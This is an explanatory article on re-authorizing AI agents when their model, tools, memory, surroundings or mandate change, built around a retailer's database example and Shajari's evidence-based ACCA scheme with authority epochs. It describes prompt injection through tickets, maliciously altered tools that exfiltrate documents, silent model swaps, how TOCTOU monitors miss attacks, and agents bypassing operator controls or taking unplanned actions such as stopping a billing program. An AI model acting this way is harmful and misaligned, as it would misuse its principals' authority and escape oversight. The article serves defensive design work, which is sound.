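# Re-authorizing AI agents when their deployment context changes

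## What re-authorization means for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and credentials that let it act over many steps. Before it changes a file, sends a payment or alters a database, some person or organisation has to permit it. That decision depends on which model is running, which tools and data it has, which network it is on, what task it is doing and for whom. These conditions make up the agent's deployment context. Re-authorization means making the decision again because time has passed or the context has changed. If a system keeps accepting a permission without re-authorization after the conditions behind it have ended, the permission is a stale authorization. Most of this vocabulary comes from computer security, which has dealt with versions of the problem for decades.

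### A database change in two places

Suppose a developer at a retailer asks an agent to move delivery dates into a new database column and delete the old one. The agent first works in a test environment, on a copy of the retailer's orders database that holds invented customers. She permits it to create, alter and delete columns in "the orders database" for the rest of the day. The agent makes a mistake on its first attempt, restores the copy and succeeds on the second. In the afternoon, the team changes one connection setting to point the agent at the production database, which receives real orders. The login works because the agent's service account exists in both places.

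Her permission was reasonable in the morning for reasons that had little to do with the agent's skill.

| Fact | Test, morning | Production, afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Invented customers | Real orders, arriving all the time |
| Cost of a wrong deletion | A few minutes to restore the copy | Every order since the last backup |
| Other programs that read the column | None | Billing and delivery |
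| Who may accept the risk | The developer, who owns the copy | The head of operations |
| Model, prompt and tools | The same | The same |
| Service account | Valid | Valid |

A login checks only the last row. The morning's success is evidence only that the change runs correctly on a small, idle copy. It doesn't show whether the same change would block a busy table for ten minutes.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization is a separate decision, which *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines as determining whether a principal may perform an action on a resource. A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action is taken. Ibrahim and Li point out that when agents are involved, the active principal may be a human, an agent working for that human, or another agent which that agent started. A credential is a secret or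 signed statement, such as a key or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The scope of a permission is the set of actions, resources and limits it covers.

In the example, authentication correctly identifies the agent both times, since it is the same agent. The scope also appears to fit, because both databases are named "orders". If the agent had used the developer's own login, the retailer could not be sure of the identity either. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log may show that an employee's account reached a system without showing whether the employee or an agent took the action.

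### One request, from agent to database

Older network security relied on a perimeter, and any user, program or attacker that got past it could reach a broad collection of resources. A zero trust system decides each request on current evidence rather than granting access because of network location or an earlier approval. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207. It assumes that an attacker is already present and that a company's own network deserves no more trust than any other. One of its rules is that permission for one resource does not automatically extend to another. Under that rule alone, the afternoon's connection needs its own decision, even though the two databases share a name.

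The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point then lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

Suppose the retailer installs a gateway in front of the production database as its enforcement point. The agent's harness, the software that carries out the actions the model chooses, sends the command that deletes the old column. The gateway holds the command and forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the agent's privileges, the state of the software it runs on, any reports of current attacks, and the production database's requirements for deletions, which in this example are an approval from operations and a backup less than an hour old. The engine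 finds neither, so it logs a refusal and the gateway keeps the connection closed. If both were in place, the administrator would issue a key for the session and configure the gateway to open the connection.

The protection re-authorization gives depends on how often it happens. The definition in SP 800-207 refers to per-request decisions, but one of its tenets grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". A session might contain one command or four hours of them. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they passed the same checkpoint, which has no further effect. Similarly, an agent that opens a session to read a table and deletes a column two hours later is still trusted because of the check it passed at the start.

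They propose moving enforcement closer to the resource, which shrinks the trusted area, and letting the administrator pause a live session for re-authorization. They list elapsed time, a request for a new resource, a change to a resource and anomalous activity as possible triggers, to be weighed against usability and cost. For the retailer, this probably means a check on every command that alters the database's structure and a lighter one on commands that only read.

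They would also like the engine to use the requester's history. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly passes 100, the engine should raise an alert. This works less well when an agent has just moved from test to production, because it has no production history to compare against and its test history consists largely of deletions.

### Withdrawing a permission during use

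The idea that a permission can end during use is older than SP 800-207. Park and Sandhu formalized it in 2004 in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. They were reacting to classical access control, in which an administrator grants a right that allows repeated access until somebody explicitly revokes it. In usage control, or UCON, the system instead determines whether the right exists when the subject attempts the access, and can keep checking while the access lasts.

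Write $s$ for the subject (here the agent), $o$ for the object (the database), $r$ for the right (altering it), and $ATT$ for the recorded attributes of each. The two simplest authorization rules are then

$$\mathrm{allowed}(s,o,r) \Rightarrow \mathrm{preA}(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)$$

$$\mathrm{stopped}(s,o,r) \Leftarrow \neg\,\mathrm{onA}(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)$$

The first applies before use. Access requires the check $\mathrm{preA}$ to succeed, though other rules may also have to be met. The second applies during use. If the ongoing check $\mathrm{onA}$ fails, the system revokes the right and ends any use in progress. A system can apply both, and Park and Sandhu expect that many will.

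Besides authorizations, which depend on attributes of the subject and object, the model has obligations and conditions. An obligation is something somebody must do before or during use, such as keeping a backup running. A condition is a fact about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. If the retailer's security team declares an alert at ten past three, a condition fails and the agent has to stop, even though neither the agent nor the database has changed. One could record "this is production" as an attribute of the database or as a condition, but it must be recorded somewhere. Park and Sandhu acknowledge the same ambiguity about a client's network address and leave the choice to the system's designer.

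The model has limits that matter for agents. The paper leaves delegation and the mechanics of enforcement for later work, and notes that systems rarely implemented ongoing authorization. Like any model of this kind, the model also cannot undo an action by stopping it. If the agent deleted the column at 3:09, the alert at 3:10 comes too late, so preventing irreversible harm depends mostly on the check before the action.

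In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) builds on UCON and zero trust, credits both, and does not claim that dynamic authorization is a new idea.

### The confused deputy

Checks of this sort test whether a program may perform an action. They can give the right answer and still fail if the program is acting for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, October 1988) describes the classic case. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that collected statistics about its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write anywhere in its home directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler held the licence and let it overwrite the billing records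 with debugging output.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence, even though no line of the program changed. To foresee the problem, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

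An agent with a production account is in much the same position. It has the account's authority so that it can make the database change, and while it works it reads tickets, comments and error messages that other people wrote. If one of these contains an instruction to copy the customer table somewhere else, and the agent follows it, a stranger has used the retailer's authority. This is called prompt injection. In the test environment, it put only invented customer data at risk. Rose and colleagues warned of the general risk in 2020: an attacker might trick a software agent into a task the attacker has no privilege to perform, and such agents may face less strict authentication than people do.

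Hardy's remedy was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would supply this reference for the debugging output, and could do so only for files they could already write to. Similarly, the retailer would give the agent access to make only this one change, instead of an account with power over the whole database. NIST's design tenets of October 2026 go further, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They combine several measures to address the confused deputy problem: explicit delegation, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), a separation between policy and what the agent decides to try, and deterministic access decisions. NIST concedes that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

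### What agents add

Unlike the Tymshare compiler, which did the same few things every day, an agent chooses its own steps. If the billing program has locked the orders table, the agent may decide to stop the program, which nobody who wrote the permission had in mind. Ibrahim and Li point out more generally that agents can take actions no one listed in a scope beforehand, while a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. Long runs make the mismatch worse because the reason for a permission granted at nine o'clock may no longer hold by noon, while the agent is still working. Agents can also delegate work. The retailer's agent might ask a second agent to check the new column, and the second agent would then act on authority from a developer who does not know it exists.

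Agents can also change themselves. Shajari points to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents as it works. A change in memory alone can matter. Suppose the retailer's agent noted in the morning that restoring the database is a quick way to recover from a mistake. That was true of the copy, but acting on the note in production is dangerous, even though the agent's name and credentials are the same as before. Shajari proposes that an agent should not keep its authority after such a change merely because its identity is the same. An agent can also move from one context to another without a person moving it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports federal guidance of October 2026 for cases in which agents in training or evaluation bypass their operators' controls.

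Employees also choose their own steps, work for hours and delegate, and companies manage with fairly static permissions for them. Shajari argues that this works because permissions were never the only thing holding employees back. An employee with the technical means and the formal right to do something may still refrain because it looks wrong in the circumstances or could end a career. Much of the restraint comes from supervision and professional duty. An organisation can build some of these restraints into software, for example by requiring a second approval, but an agent has no career to lose. The argument is about institutions and doesn't measure how models behave, but it explains why a loose permission that an employee has held for years without harm might do harm when given to an agent.

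### Capability, permission and justified permission

Capability is what the agent can do, and permission is what the systems around it will accept. A permission is justified as long as current facts and policy support it. The retailer's agent was capable of deleting the column throughout the day. It also had permission throughout, since the account worked in both places, but that permission stopped being justified when the team edited the connection setting.

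An agent's authorization can also end without the agent being moved. In Shajari's example, the evaluation of a trading agent assumed a certain level of market volatility. A severe disruption makes that assumption false, even though the model, strategy, tools and credentials haven't changed. The agent should then take smaller positions or get human approval for each trade. Microsoft describes a more ordinary case in its security guidance for customers who run agents on its platform. Its risk detection may rate an agent as high-risk, but the platform keeps issuing access tokens to that agent unless the customer has set a policy that acts on the rating.

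"Justified permission" could be seen as just permission under a better policy. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposal for controlling chains of agents, raises a similar objection to its own approach, that a sufficiently expressive policy engine could take the extra facts into account if somebody supplied them. The objection is right for the database example. If the developer's permission had named the test copy by a unique identifier, the production gateway could have refused the agent in the afternoon without anyone having to notice the change. But supplying all the relevant facts is hard, because no policy lists every fact that made a permission sensible, and an engine cannot compare facts that nobody reports to it. Shajari's own system, which tries to track the evidence behind each permission, has so far run only in a simulated trading setting.

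Re-authorization can end in approval. The head of operations might look at the test results, order a fresh backup, warn the billing team, and permit this one change for the next hour. The same agent then deletes the same column with the same command, but now someone with the authority to accept the risk to real orders has accepted it.

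## Recognising a change that should trigger a new check

For example, a head of operations might permit an agent to make one change to the orders database within the next hour, relying on test results and a fresh backup. Those reasons might no longer hold if the model's provider installs an update or the backup turns out to be unreadable before the hour is up, but the agent's login would still work. Someone has to decide in advance which such events should require a new decision on whether the agent may proceed.

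A change that should trigger a new check can occur in the agent, its surroundings or its mandate. The mandate consists of the agent's task, the principal it acts for and how much risk that principal accepts.

| Where | What changes | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model version | The provider updates the model and keeps its name |
| Agent | Prompt | Someone deletes the line "ask before deleting a column" |
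| Agent | Tools | The maker of a backup tool rewrites its description after approval |
| Agent | Memory | The agent saves a note that restoring the database is a quick fix |
| Agent | Sub-agents | The agent hands part of the work to a second agent |
| Surroundings | Network | A firewall edit opens a route to the payment system |
| Surroundings | Data | The table grows from 50,000 rows to 40 million |
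| Surroundings | Safeguards | The hourly backup stops without an error message |
| Surroundings | Operating conditions | A sale begins and orders arrive ten times as fast |
| Mandate | Task | The developer also wants duplicate customers merged |
| Mandate | Principal | The developer leaves the team that owns the database |
| Mandate | Risk policy | The company forbids structural changes in December |

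A model update behind an unchanged name is easy to miss because identity checks cover keys and names. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, point out that swapping the model leaves the agent's key and certificate unchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to signal material changes, such as fine-tuning or a capability upgrade, and deployers to attest their agents again afterwards. That helps only if the developer considers the change material. A provider might regard a slightly faster version as routine, even though the retailer tested only the slower one.

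Tools can also change without the user being told. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface from Anthropic. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing these tools, gives the example of a user who approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper. Its maker later alters it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, but keeps the label "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". The client program recognises an approved tool by its name and doesn't compare the full definition at each call, so the user gets no new approval request. A change to the description alone can do damage, because the model reads it to decide when and how to use the tool. A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools whose requests start going to a different server and tools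 that rely on a library with a malicious update.

Adding a sub-agent may involve several changes at once. A sub-agent can have a hidden prompt, a separate memory and its own credentials (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

### Binding a credential to a configuration

The most direct way to catch changes inside the agent is configuration binding, which ties a credential to the exact setup that somebody approved. It uses a hash function, which reduces a text of any length to a short digest. Changing one character of the text changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same digest. The procedure has five steps.

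1. At approval, the retailer writes a manifest listing the model identifier, the prompt, the tools and any saved memory that it wants to hold fixed.
2. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that identical setups always produce identical text.
3. It computes the digest of that text and signs a credential that contains it.
4. When the agent requests access, a checker outside the agent builds the manifest again from what is now running and computes a new digest.
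5. If the digests match, the check passes. If they differ, the credential stops working until a responsible person approves the new setup and issues another.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, works this out for tools. If tool $i$ has the identifier $s_i$, version $v_i$, code digest $h_i$ and permissions $P_i$, the certificate commits the agent to

$$H^{\mathrm{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\mathrm{canonical}(\{(s_i, v_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

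and the verifier allows access at time $t$ only if the digest of the current tools, $H(t)$, equals $H^{\mathrm{cert}}$. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent with a certificate for writing code and running unit tests picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The digest changes, so the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorizes the larger set of tools. A tool with new code under its old name and version also changes the digest, because $h_i$ is different.

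*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) proposes a similar "agent checksum" of the system prompt, tools and model parameters. An authorization server verifies the checksum before issuing a token and returns a specific error if it doesn't match. The proposal is an individual draft and has no formal standing as an internet standard.

Nguyen and Husain tested a check of this kind in a simulation of organisations whose agents call one another. They ran each attack on five agent models, with five wordings and three repetitions. When they replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo but kept the same key and certificate, the system without the check stopped none of the attempts, because the replacement did the job and nothing revealed the swap. With the check, the system stopped all of them. When they edited the system prompt, the system stopped 27% of attempts without the check, because the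 model happened to refuse, and 100% with it.

The 100% figures are close to guaranteed, because the check compares the same value that the attack alters, and the simulation ran it inside a single process. The 0% figure is more informative, because it shows that a valid identity is weak evidence of what is running behind it. The check also ran only when a request first entered the system, not at any agents the request reached later. It identified a tool's code by its module and function name, so an edit inside the function would apparently have passed.

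A digest of a model's name is much weaker than a digest of the model. If the retailer rents the model over the internet, it never holds the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and the name gives the same digest after the provider's update. Zhou's software remedy is replay, in which a verifier runs recorded inputs again and flags outputs that differ by more than a declared threshold. Suppose a substitute model would fail a share $\varepsilon$ of these checks. It passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so after $n$ passes one can say with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

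$$\varepsilon \le 1-\alpha^{1/n},$$

which is Zhou's bound. At 95% confidence, a hundred passes still leave room for a model that differs on about 3% of calls, which may be too many if some of those calls delete columns. Replay also needs a model that gives nearly the same output twice, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in this respect across nine models. And the verifier needs outputs from before the update, since two runs made afterwards would both come from the new model.

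### Measured boot and workload attestation

Configuration binding depends on an accurate report of what is running. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, this report comes from the machine hosting the calling agent. They acknowledge that a receiving organisation can detect an unauthorised change on a trustworthy host but cannot detect a false report from a compromised one.

Measured boot makes it harder to falsify reports of what software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software before running it and stores the digest in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected chip or its virtual equivalent. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), checks each digest against a reference value and continues the boot only if they match. It then measures the agent's code, models and policy. To save time, Omega measures only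 the components added since the last measurement.

Attestation presents such measurements to another party as signed evidence. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) lists workload attestation among its principles, under which the system processes a request only if the downstream agent or tool proves it is running in a trusted state.

For the retailer, measured boot could establish that the right agent program started on an unmodified machine at nine o'clock, but it would not reveal a tool that the agent added at ten. For this reason, Zhou argues that hardware attestation does not replace a digest of the tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the reverse failure, in which an agent presents a correctly issued workload identity while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. It concludes that verified hardware is not enough, and that an agent's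 capabilities need attestation too. A retailer whose agent has consequential permissions would therefore want both methods, using hardware attestation to verify the program that computes the configuration digest.

Attestation can also detect some changes in an agent's surroundings. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) places the agent and a published safeguard together inside protected hardware, so the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through the safeguard. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement of the safeguard program and a digest of the response. If the safeguard is turned off, the statements stop. Each statement shows that the safeguard ran, but the safeguard may still have made the wrong decision.

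Attestation can also cover what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputing clusters that tests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This could catch a change that no digest covers. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that the same prompt may lead to materially different actions on successive runs, so behaviour cannot identify an agent. This is less of a problem for AEGIS, which compares actions with the job's limits rather than with the agent's past actions.

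### From evidence to permission

Suppose that the agent, its tools and its machine all stay the same and a sale begins. No digest changes. To deal with such cases, Shajari starts from the evidence behind a permission. The approach, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), first records the current state as

$$X_t = \langle S_t, D_t, O_t, H_t, B_t \rangle$$

Here $S_t$ is the agent's own setup, including its model, prompt, tools and memory. $D_t$ covers the services and security controls the agent depends on, $O_t$ covers the operating conditions, and $H_t$ covers the people and organisations involved. $B_t$ summarises the agent's recent behaviour, for example whether it keeps to its task. $B_t$ is included because an agent can begin to act strangely when nothing else has changed.

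A piece of evidence $e$ has to pass two tests. It must be valid at time $t$, which depends on matters such as whether it is authentic and unexpired. It must also be applicable, meaning that the current state satisfies the assumptions under which it can support a conclusion. If $E_t$ is all the evidence on file, the part that counts is

$$E_t^* = \{\, e \in E_t \mid \mathrm{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \mathrm{Applicable}(e, X_t) \,\}$$

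The retailer's morning test report is still valid in the afternoon, since it is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it. But it describes a small, idle copy, so it isn't applicable to a busy table with 40 million rows. Many systems check only whether a certificate or report has expired, so they can accept a valid report that isn't applicable.

The evidence in $E_t^*$ supports a set of claims $C_t$, such as "this change locks the table for less than five seconds". A profile for the domain, such as trading, specifies which evidence supports which claims. The principal $u$ has a risk policy $P_u$ and sets a ceiling, the most that the agent may ever do. Leaving out some of Shajari's subscripts and writing $A$ for the ceiling, the permissions now in force are

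$$A_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(t)} = F(A, X_t, E_t^*, C_t, P_u), \qquad A_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(t)} \preceq A$$

$F$ computes what the agent may do now from the ceiling, the state, the usable evidence, the claims and the policy. The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive in any respect". Permissions have many dimensions, including actions, resources, value limits and approvals, so two sets are not always comparable. For example, permission to alter every table with approval cannot be ranked against permission to alter a single table without approval, because the first covers more tables but the second has no approval requirement.

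Suppose the retailer's ceiling allows unattended changes to the orders database, and its policy permits them only while the five-second claim holds. When the agent moves to production, the morning report is no longer in $E_t^*$, so the claim is no longer supported and the agent needs approval from operations for each change, even though nobody has edited the policy or lowered the ceiling. If the team then repeats the test on a full-size replica under realistic traffic, the claim may hold again and the agent can regain its earlier permission. More evidence cannot extend the agent's permissions beyond the ceiling, which only the principal or another authorised process can raise.

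The same evidence can lead to different permissions. In one of Shajari's examples, two principals use a trading model that has had little assessment. One principal's policy forbids it from placing orders, while the other's allows simulated trades, subject to value limits and human confirmation.

### Changes that might matter and changes that do

Rechecking every permission after every event would be wasteful. ACCA therefore keeps a dependency graph, in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ means that $y$ may depend on $x$. Shajari gives this path for a trading agent:

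$$M_1 \to e_{17} \to C_{\text{model-high}} \to A_{\text{live}}$$

Evaluation $e_{17}$ tested model $M_1$. Its result supports a claim of high confidence in the model, which in turn supports permission to trade live. If someone replaces $M_1$ with an untested model, ACCA follows the arrows and re-examines only those items. The same permission also depends, through another piece of evidence, on the assumption that market volatility stays below some limit. The retailer could similarly record that permission for unattended changes depends on the lock test, which in turn depends on the assumption of "fewer than a million rows".

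Following the arrows only produces a list of candidates. Shajari calls a change authorization-relevant if it can alter the evidence, the claims, the outcome of a policy rule, the conditions for a particular action, or the permissions themselves. The change is authority-material only if recalculating the permissions gives a different result. A new model is usually authorization-relevant, but the permissions may stay the same if other evidence already covers it.

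In one example, an agent may place orders of up to \$10,000 and is authorized to place one for \$8,000, on the condition that the compliance department clears it first. If compliance withdraws its clearance, the system has to decide on the order again, and under the example's policy it refuses. The agent may still place other orders up to the same limit, so the change is relevant but not material. If failed evidence leads the policy to cut the limit to \$5,000, the change is material. Only a material change advances the authority epoch, a version number that allows later checks to reject older approvals. A fall in the account balance might make the order impossible to carry out, but it affects permission only if a rule or a piece of evidence depends on the balance.

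The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an agent needs a new check. A market crash may be irrelevant to an agent that only summarises news, while one changed line in a configuration file may invalidate the reasons for allowing another agent to trade live.

### Memory, small edits and missing dependencies

An agent's memory can change at every step, so a digest that included all of it would invalidate the credential almost continuously. Zhou leaves out memory and conversation, arguing that tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while context determines which actions the agent chooses and changes constantly. This division is reasonable for detecting new powers, but it does not help with the retailer's agent, which could always restore the database and became dangerous when it saved a note recommending this. Nguyen and Husain's results show a related gap. Their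 system stopped 51% of prompt injection attempts with no defences and 52% with all of its blocking checks on, because none of those checks covered the content that an agent reads.

ACCA includes persistent memory in the agent's state, but it recalculates permissions only when a change is relevant to them. Shajari describes three responses to a relevant change. The system can restrict the agent to sandboxed or supervised work until new test results are available, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all permissions if the original evidence explicitly covers that kind of learning. The third response looks most practical for an agent that learns all day. The retailer would test it with many different memories and accept any later memory of a similar kind, though somebody would have to define "similar". Shajari's experiments include a replaced model but no agent that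 learns while it runs, so it is unknown how well this works. A simpler compromise would be to hash the saved notes and ignore the working conversation. That would have caught the note about restoring the database, but every harmless note would also need a new approval.

Trivial edits cause a milder version of the same problem. Zhou's canonical form and the normalization of tool signatures and source code in Goswami's draft can remove differences in formatting, but not in wording. Correcting a typo in the prompt and deleting the word "not" both change the digest, which doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes ETDI's rule that any functional change to a tool needs a new signature and explicit re-authorization. Somebody still has to decide which changes are functional. If the head of operations has to approve every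 corrected typo, they will probably stop reading the requests.

ACCA treats a changed digest as a reason to check the agent again, and lets it continue if its permissions come out the same. This check still takes work, because showing that a reworded prompt behaves like the old one means running tests. Gradual drift is another danger, which *MCP-38* describes as a series of small edits that turn a harmless tool into a malicious one without any single edit raising an alarm. A digest would flag each edit, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might approve them all. Comparing each version with the one originally examined would be safer.

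Missing dependencies are more serious because they produce no warning. A digest covers only what goes into the manifest. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description (name, version and interface), so the provider can change the underlying code unnoticed. ACCA follows only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. If nobody recorded that the lock test assumed an idle table, the start of a sale isn't linked to any evidence and the permission remains in force. Shajari acknowledges this problem and adds that a declared dependency is no better if monitoring misses the change or reports it late.

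One partial remedy is for whoever produces a test result to declare its assumptions once. Another is for software to trace them from how the result was derived. Shajari's paper suggests both as future work. Refusing all unlisted actions by default limits what an agent can do with a newly acquired tool, but doesn't help when a listed action becomes dangerous under unforeseen conditions. An expiry time is cruder but perhaps the most dependable of these measures, since it works even if nobody notices a change. The head of operations gave permission for one hour, so the agent can act on it for at most an hour after an undetected change.

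Nobody has measured how many relevant changes such a system would miss in a real deployment. Shajari's experiments feed each change directly to the system, so they test how it responds to a change, not whether it detects one. They also don't compare ACCA with a carefully written list of rules such as "if the model changes, withdraw these permissions", and Shajari does not claim that a dependency graph takes less work to maintain than such a list. Making the system more sensitive could let an attacker who can produce alarming evidence at will repeatedly cut an agent's permissions and halt legitimate work. Requiring a second source for ambiguous signals would make this harder but would delay the response to a real failure, and Shajari has not tested how best to balance the two.

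## Checking permission again at the moment of action

Suppose the retailer notices at 2:10 that its hourly backup has failed and immediately withdraws the agent's permission to delete columns. The gateway approved a deletion a minute earlier, and that command is still waiting in a queue. Unless something checks the permission again before the command runs, the deletion will go ahead.

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after it has changed. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file for another before the program writes. The usual remedy is to make the check and the use atomic, so that nothing else can happen between them, or to lock the file until the program has finished.

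With an agent, the check and the use are often separate tool calls, and the model reasons in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw using 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language-model agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then examined the correct sequence of calls for each task to see whether a later call assumes that something read earlier, such as a calendar, is unchanged. This was true of 56 of the 66 tasks. The flaw is therefore possible in most ordinary tasks with several steps, though the count doesn't show how often the data would change between the two calls.

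They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between check and use, and reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second is a monitor that stops the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. It caught only 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's correct answers and 14% among the agent's own plans, probably because it relied on tool descriptions alone. The third combines two risky tools into one operation. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

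With all three defences on, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. On 66 tasks, flawed runs fell from about eight to about five, which could be partly chance. The shorter gap is a clearer gain. However, fusing the calls saves time because the model no longer interprets the first result before making the second call, so it also can't cancel the second call if the first result is alarming.

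The gap can also occur within one step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a case in which a browser agent chooses a target on a page, and the page changes before the click arrives. For example, a button for cancelling an order might turn into one for confirming it. The paper contrasts this with the gap between tool calls. A monitor that looks for risky pairs of calls would miss the gap within a step because there is only one call.

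The permission itself can also go out of date, just as facts about the world do in all these cases. Shajari cites an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in which a procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with its old token. OWASP recommends authorizing each action again.

### Rejecting an approval from an earlier epoch

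ACCA, Shajari's system for deriving permissions from current evidence, handles this with the authority epoch. Each agent has one epoch for each principal it acts for. Writing $t^-$ and $t^+$ for the moments just before and after the system recalculates the permissions $A_{\mathrm{eff}}$,

$$\mathrm{Epoch}_{t^+} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Epoch}_{t^-} + 1 & \text{if } A_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(t^+)} \neq A_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(t^-)} \\ \mathrm{Epoch}_{t^-} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

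Shajari illustrates its use with a trade that waits in a queue.

1. The agent asks to place an order. The system approves it under epoch 41 and attaches that number to the approval.
2. The order goes into a queue.
3. New evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. The permissions have changed, so the epoch becomes 42.
4. A worker program takes the order from the queue and presents it with its approval.
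5. The enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and rejects the approval.
6. If policy allows another attempt, the order goes through the whole authorization again under epoch 42.

If $\epsilon_q$ is the epoch attached to request $q$, the rule in step 5 is

$$\epsilon_q \neq \mathrm{Epoch}_t \Rightarrow \mathrm{Deny}(q).$$

This rejects the old approval, not the order itself, so an order within the new limit may still pass at step 6. Because nobody edited a policy in this example, a system that revokes approvals only when an administrator changes a policy or a static permission would have let the order through.

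The epoch number only increases. If the market calms and the agent regains exactly the permissions it had at the start, the epoch becomes 43 and the approval from epoch 41 remains invalid. This rule is stricter than comparing permissions, and probably wise, because a decision made before a disruption should be reviewed afterward.

A single number covers all the permissions an agent holds from one principal, so lowering the agent's limit on share orders also cancels a pending approval for something unrelated. Shajari suggests using separate numbers for each task or resource but hasn't built this.

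The epoch also misses changes that affect only one order, such as the withdrawn compliance clearance for the \$8,000 order. ACCA's design includes a second version number that changes when the basis for an individual approval changes, but the prototype doesn't have it yet.

### Where the last check happens

Comparing two numbers leaves a gap if the epoch can change between the comparison and the action. How much this matters depends on where the comparison happens, and Shajari distinguishes five arrangements.

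| Where the system compares epochs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| On receiving the request | The action may run long after the permission has changed |
| Just before calling an outside service | The permission may change before the service accepts the call |
| On recording a protected instruction to act | The outside service may accept the instruction later, on its own terms |
| Inside the outside service | Protection depends on how the service synchronises and accepts requests |
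| In the same transaction as the change to the data | Very little, provided the epoch and the data really share one transaction |

The retailer may be able to use the last arrangement because it controls its own database. It could store the current epoch there and have one transaction lock the epoch, compare it with the epoch in the approval, and delete the column only if they match. The epoch then couldn't change between the check and the deletion. If it changed before the transaction, the deletion would fail, and if it changed afterward, the deletion would still have been authorized when it happened. This works only if the database can alter its structure inside a transaction and the agent has no other way to reach the table.

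A trading firm usually can't do this with an outside broker, which knows nothing about the firm's epochs. Checking just before the call keeps the gap short, but starting a new epoch can't reverse an order the broker has already irrevocably accepted.

### What ACCA's tests cover

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and ran it against a simulated broker. Each scenario introduces a change or an attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, and records the result.

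| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to trade options and an unlisted derivative | The system refuses both before they reach the broker |
| An untested model replaces the approved one | The agent's permissions shrink |
| The market enters unfamiliar conditions and later returns to normal | The order limit falls from \$10,000 to \$1,000 and live trading stops under epoch 2, then the earlier permissions return under epoch 3 |
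| Two principals with different policies face the same evidence | One policy allows no live trading, the other allows live orders up to \$5,000 |
| Somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing happens, and an earlier approval still works |
| The agent presents an approval from epoch 1 during epoch 2 | The gateway rejects it, and the broker receives no call |

The dashboard scenario is a useful control because a system that cancelled every approval after every change would do well on the last row but be useless in practice.

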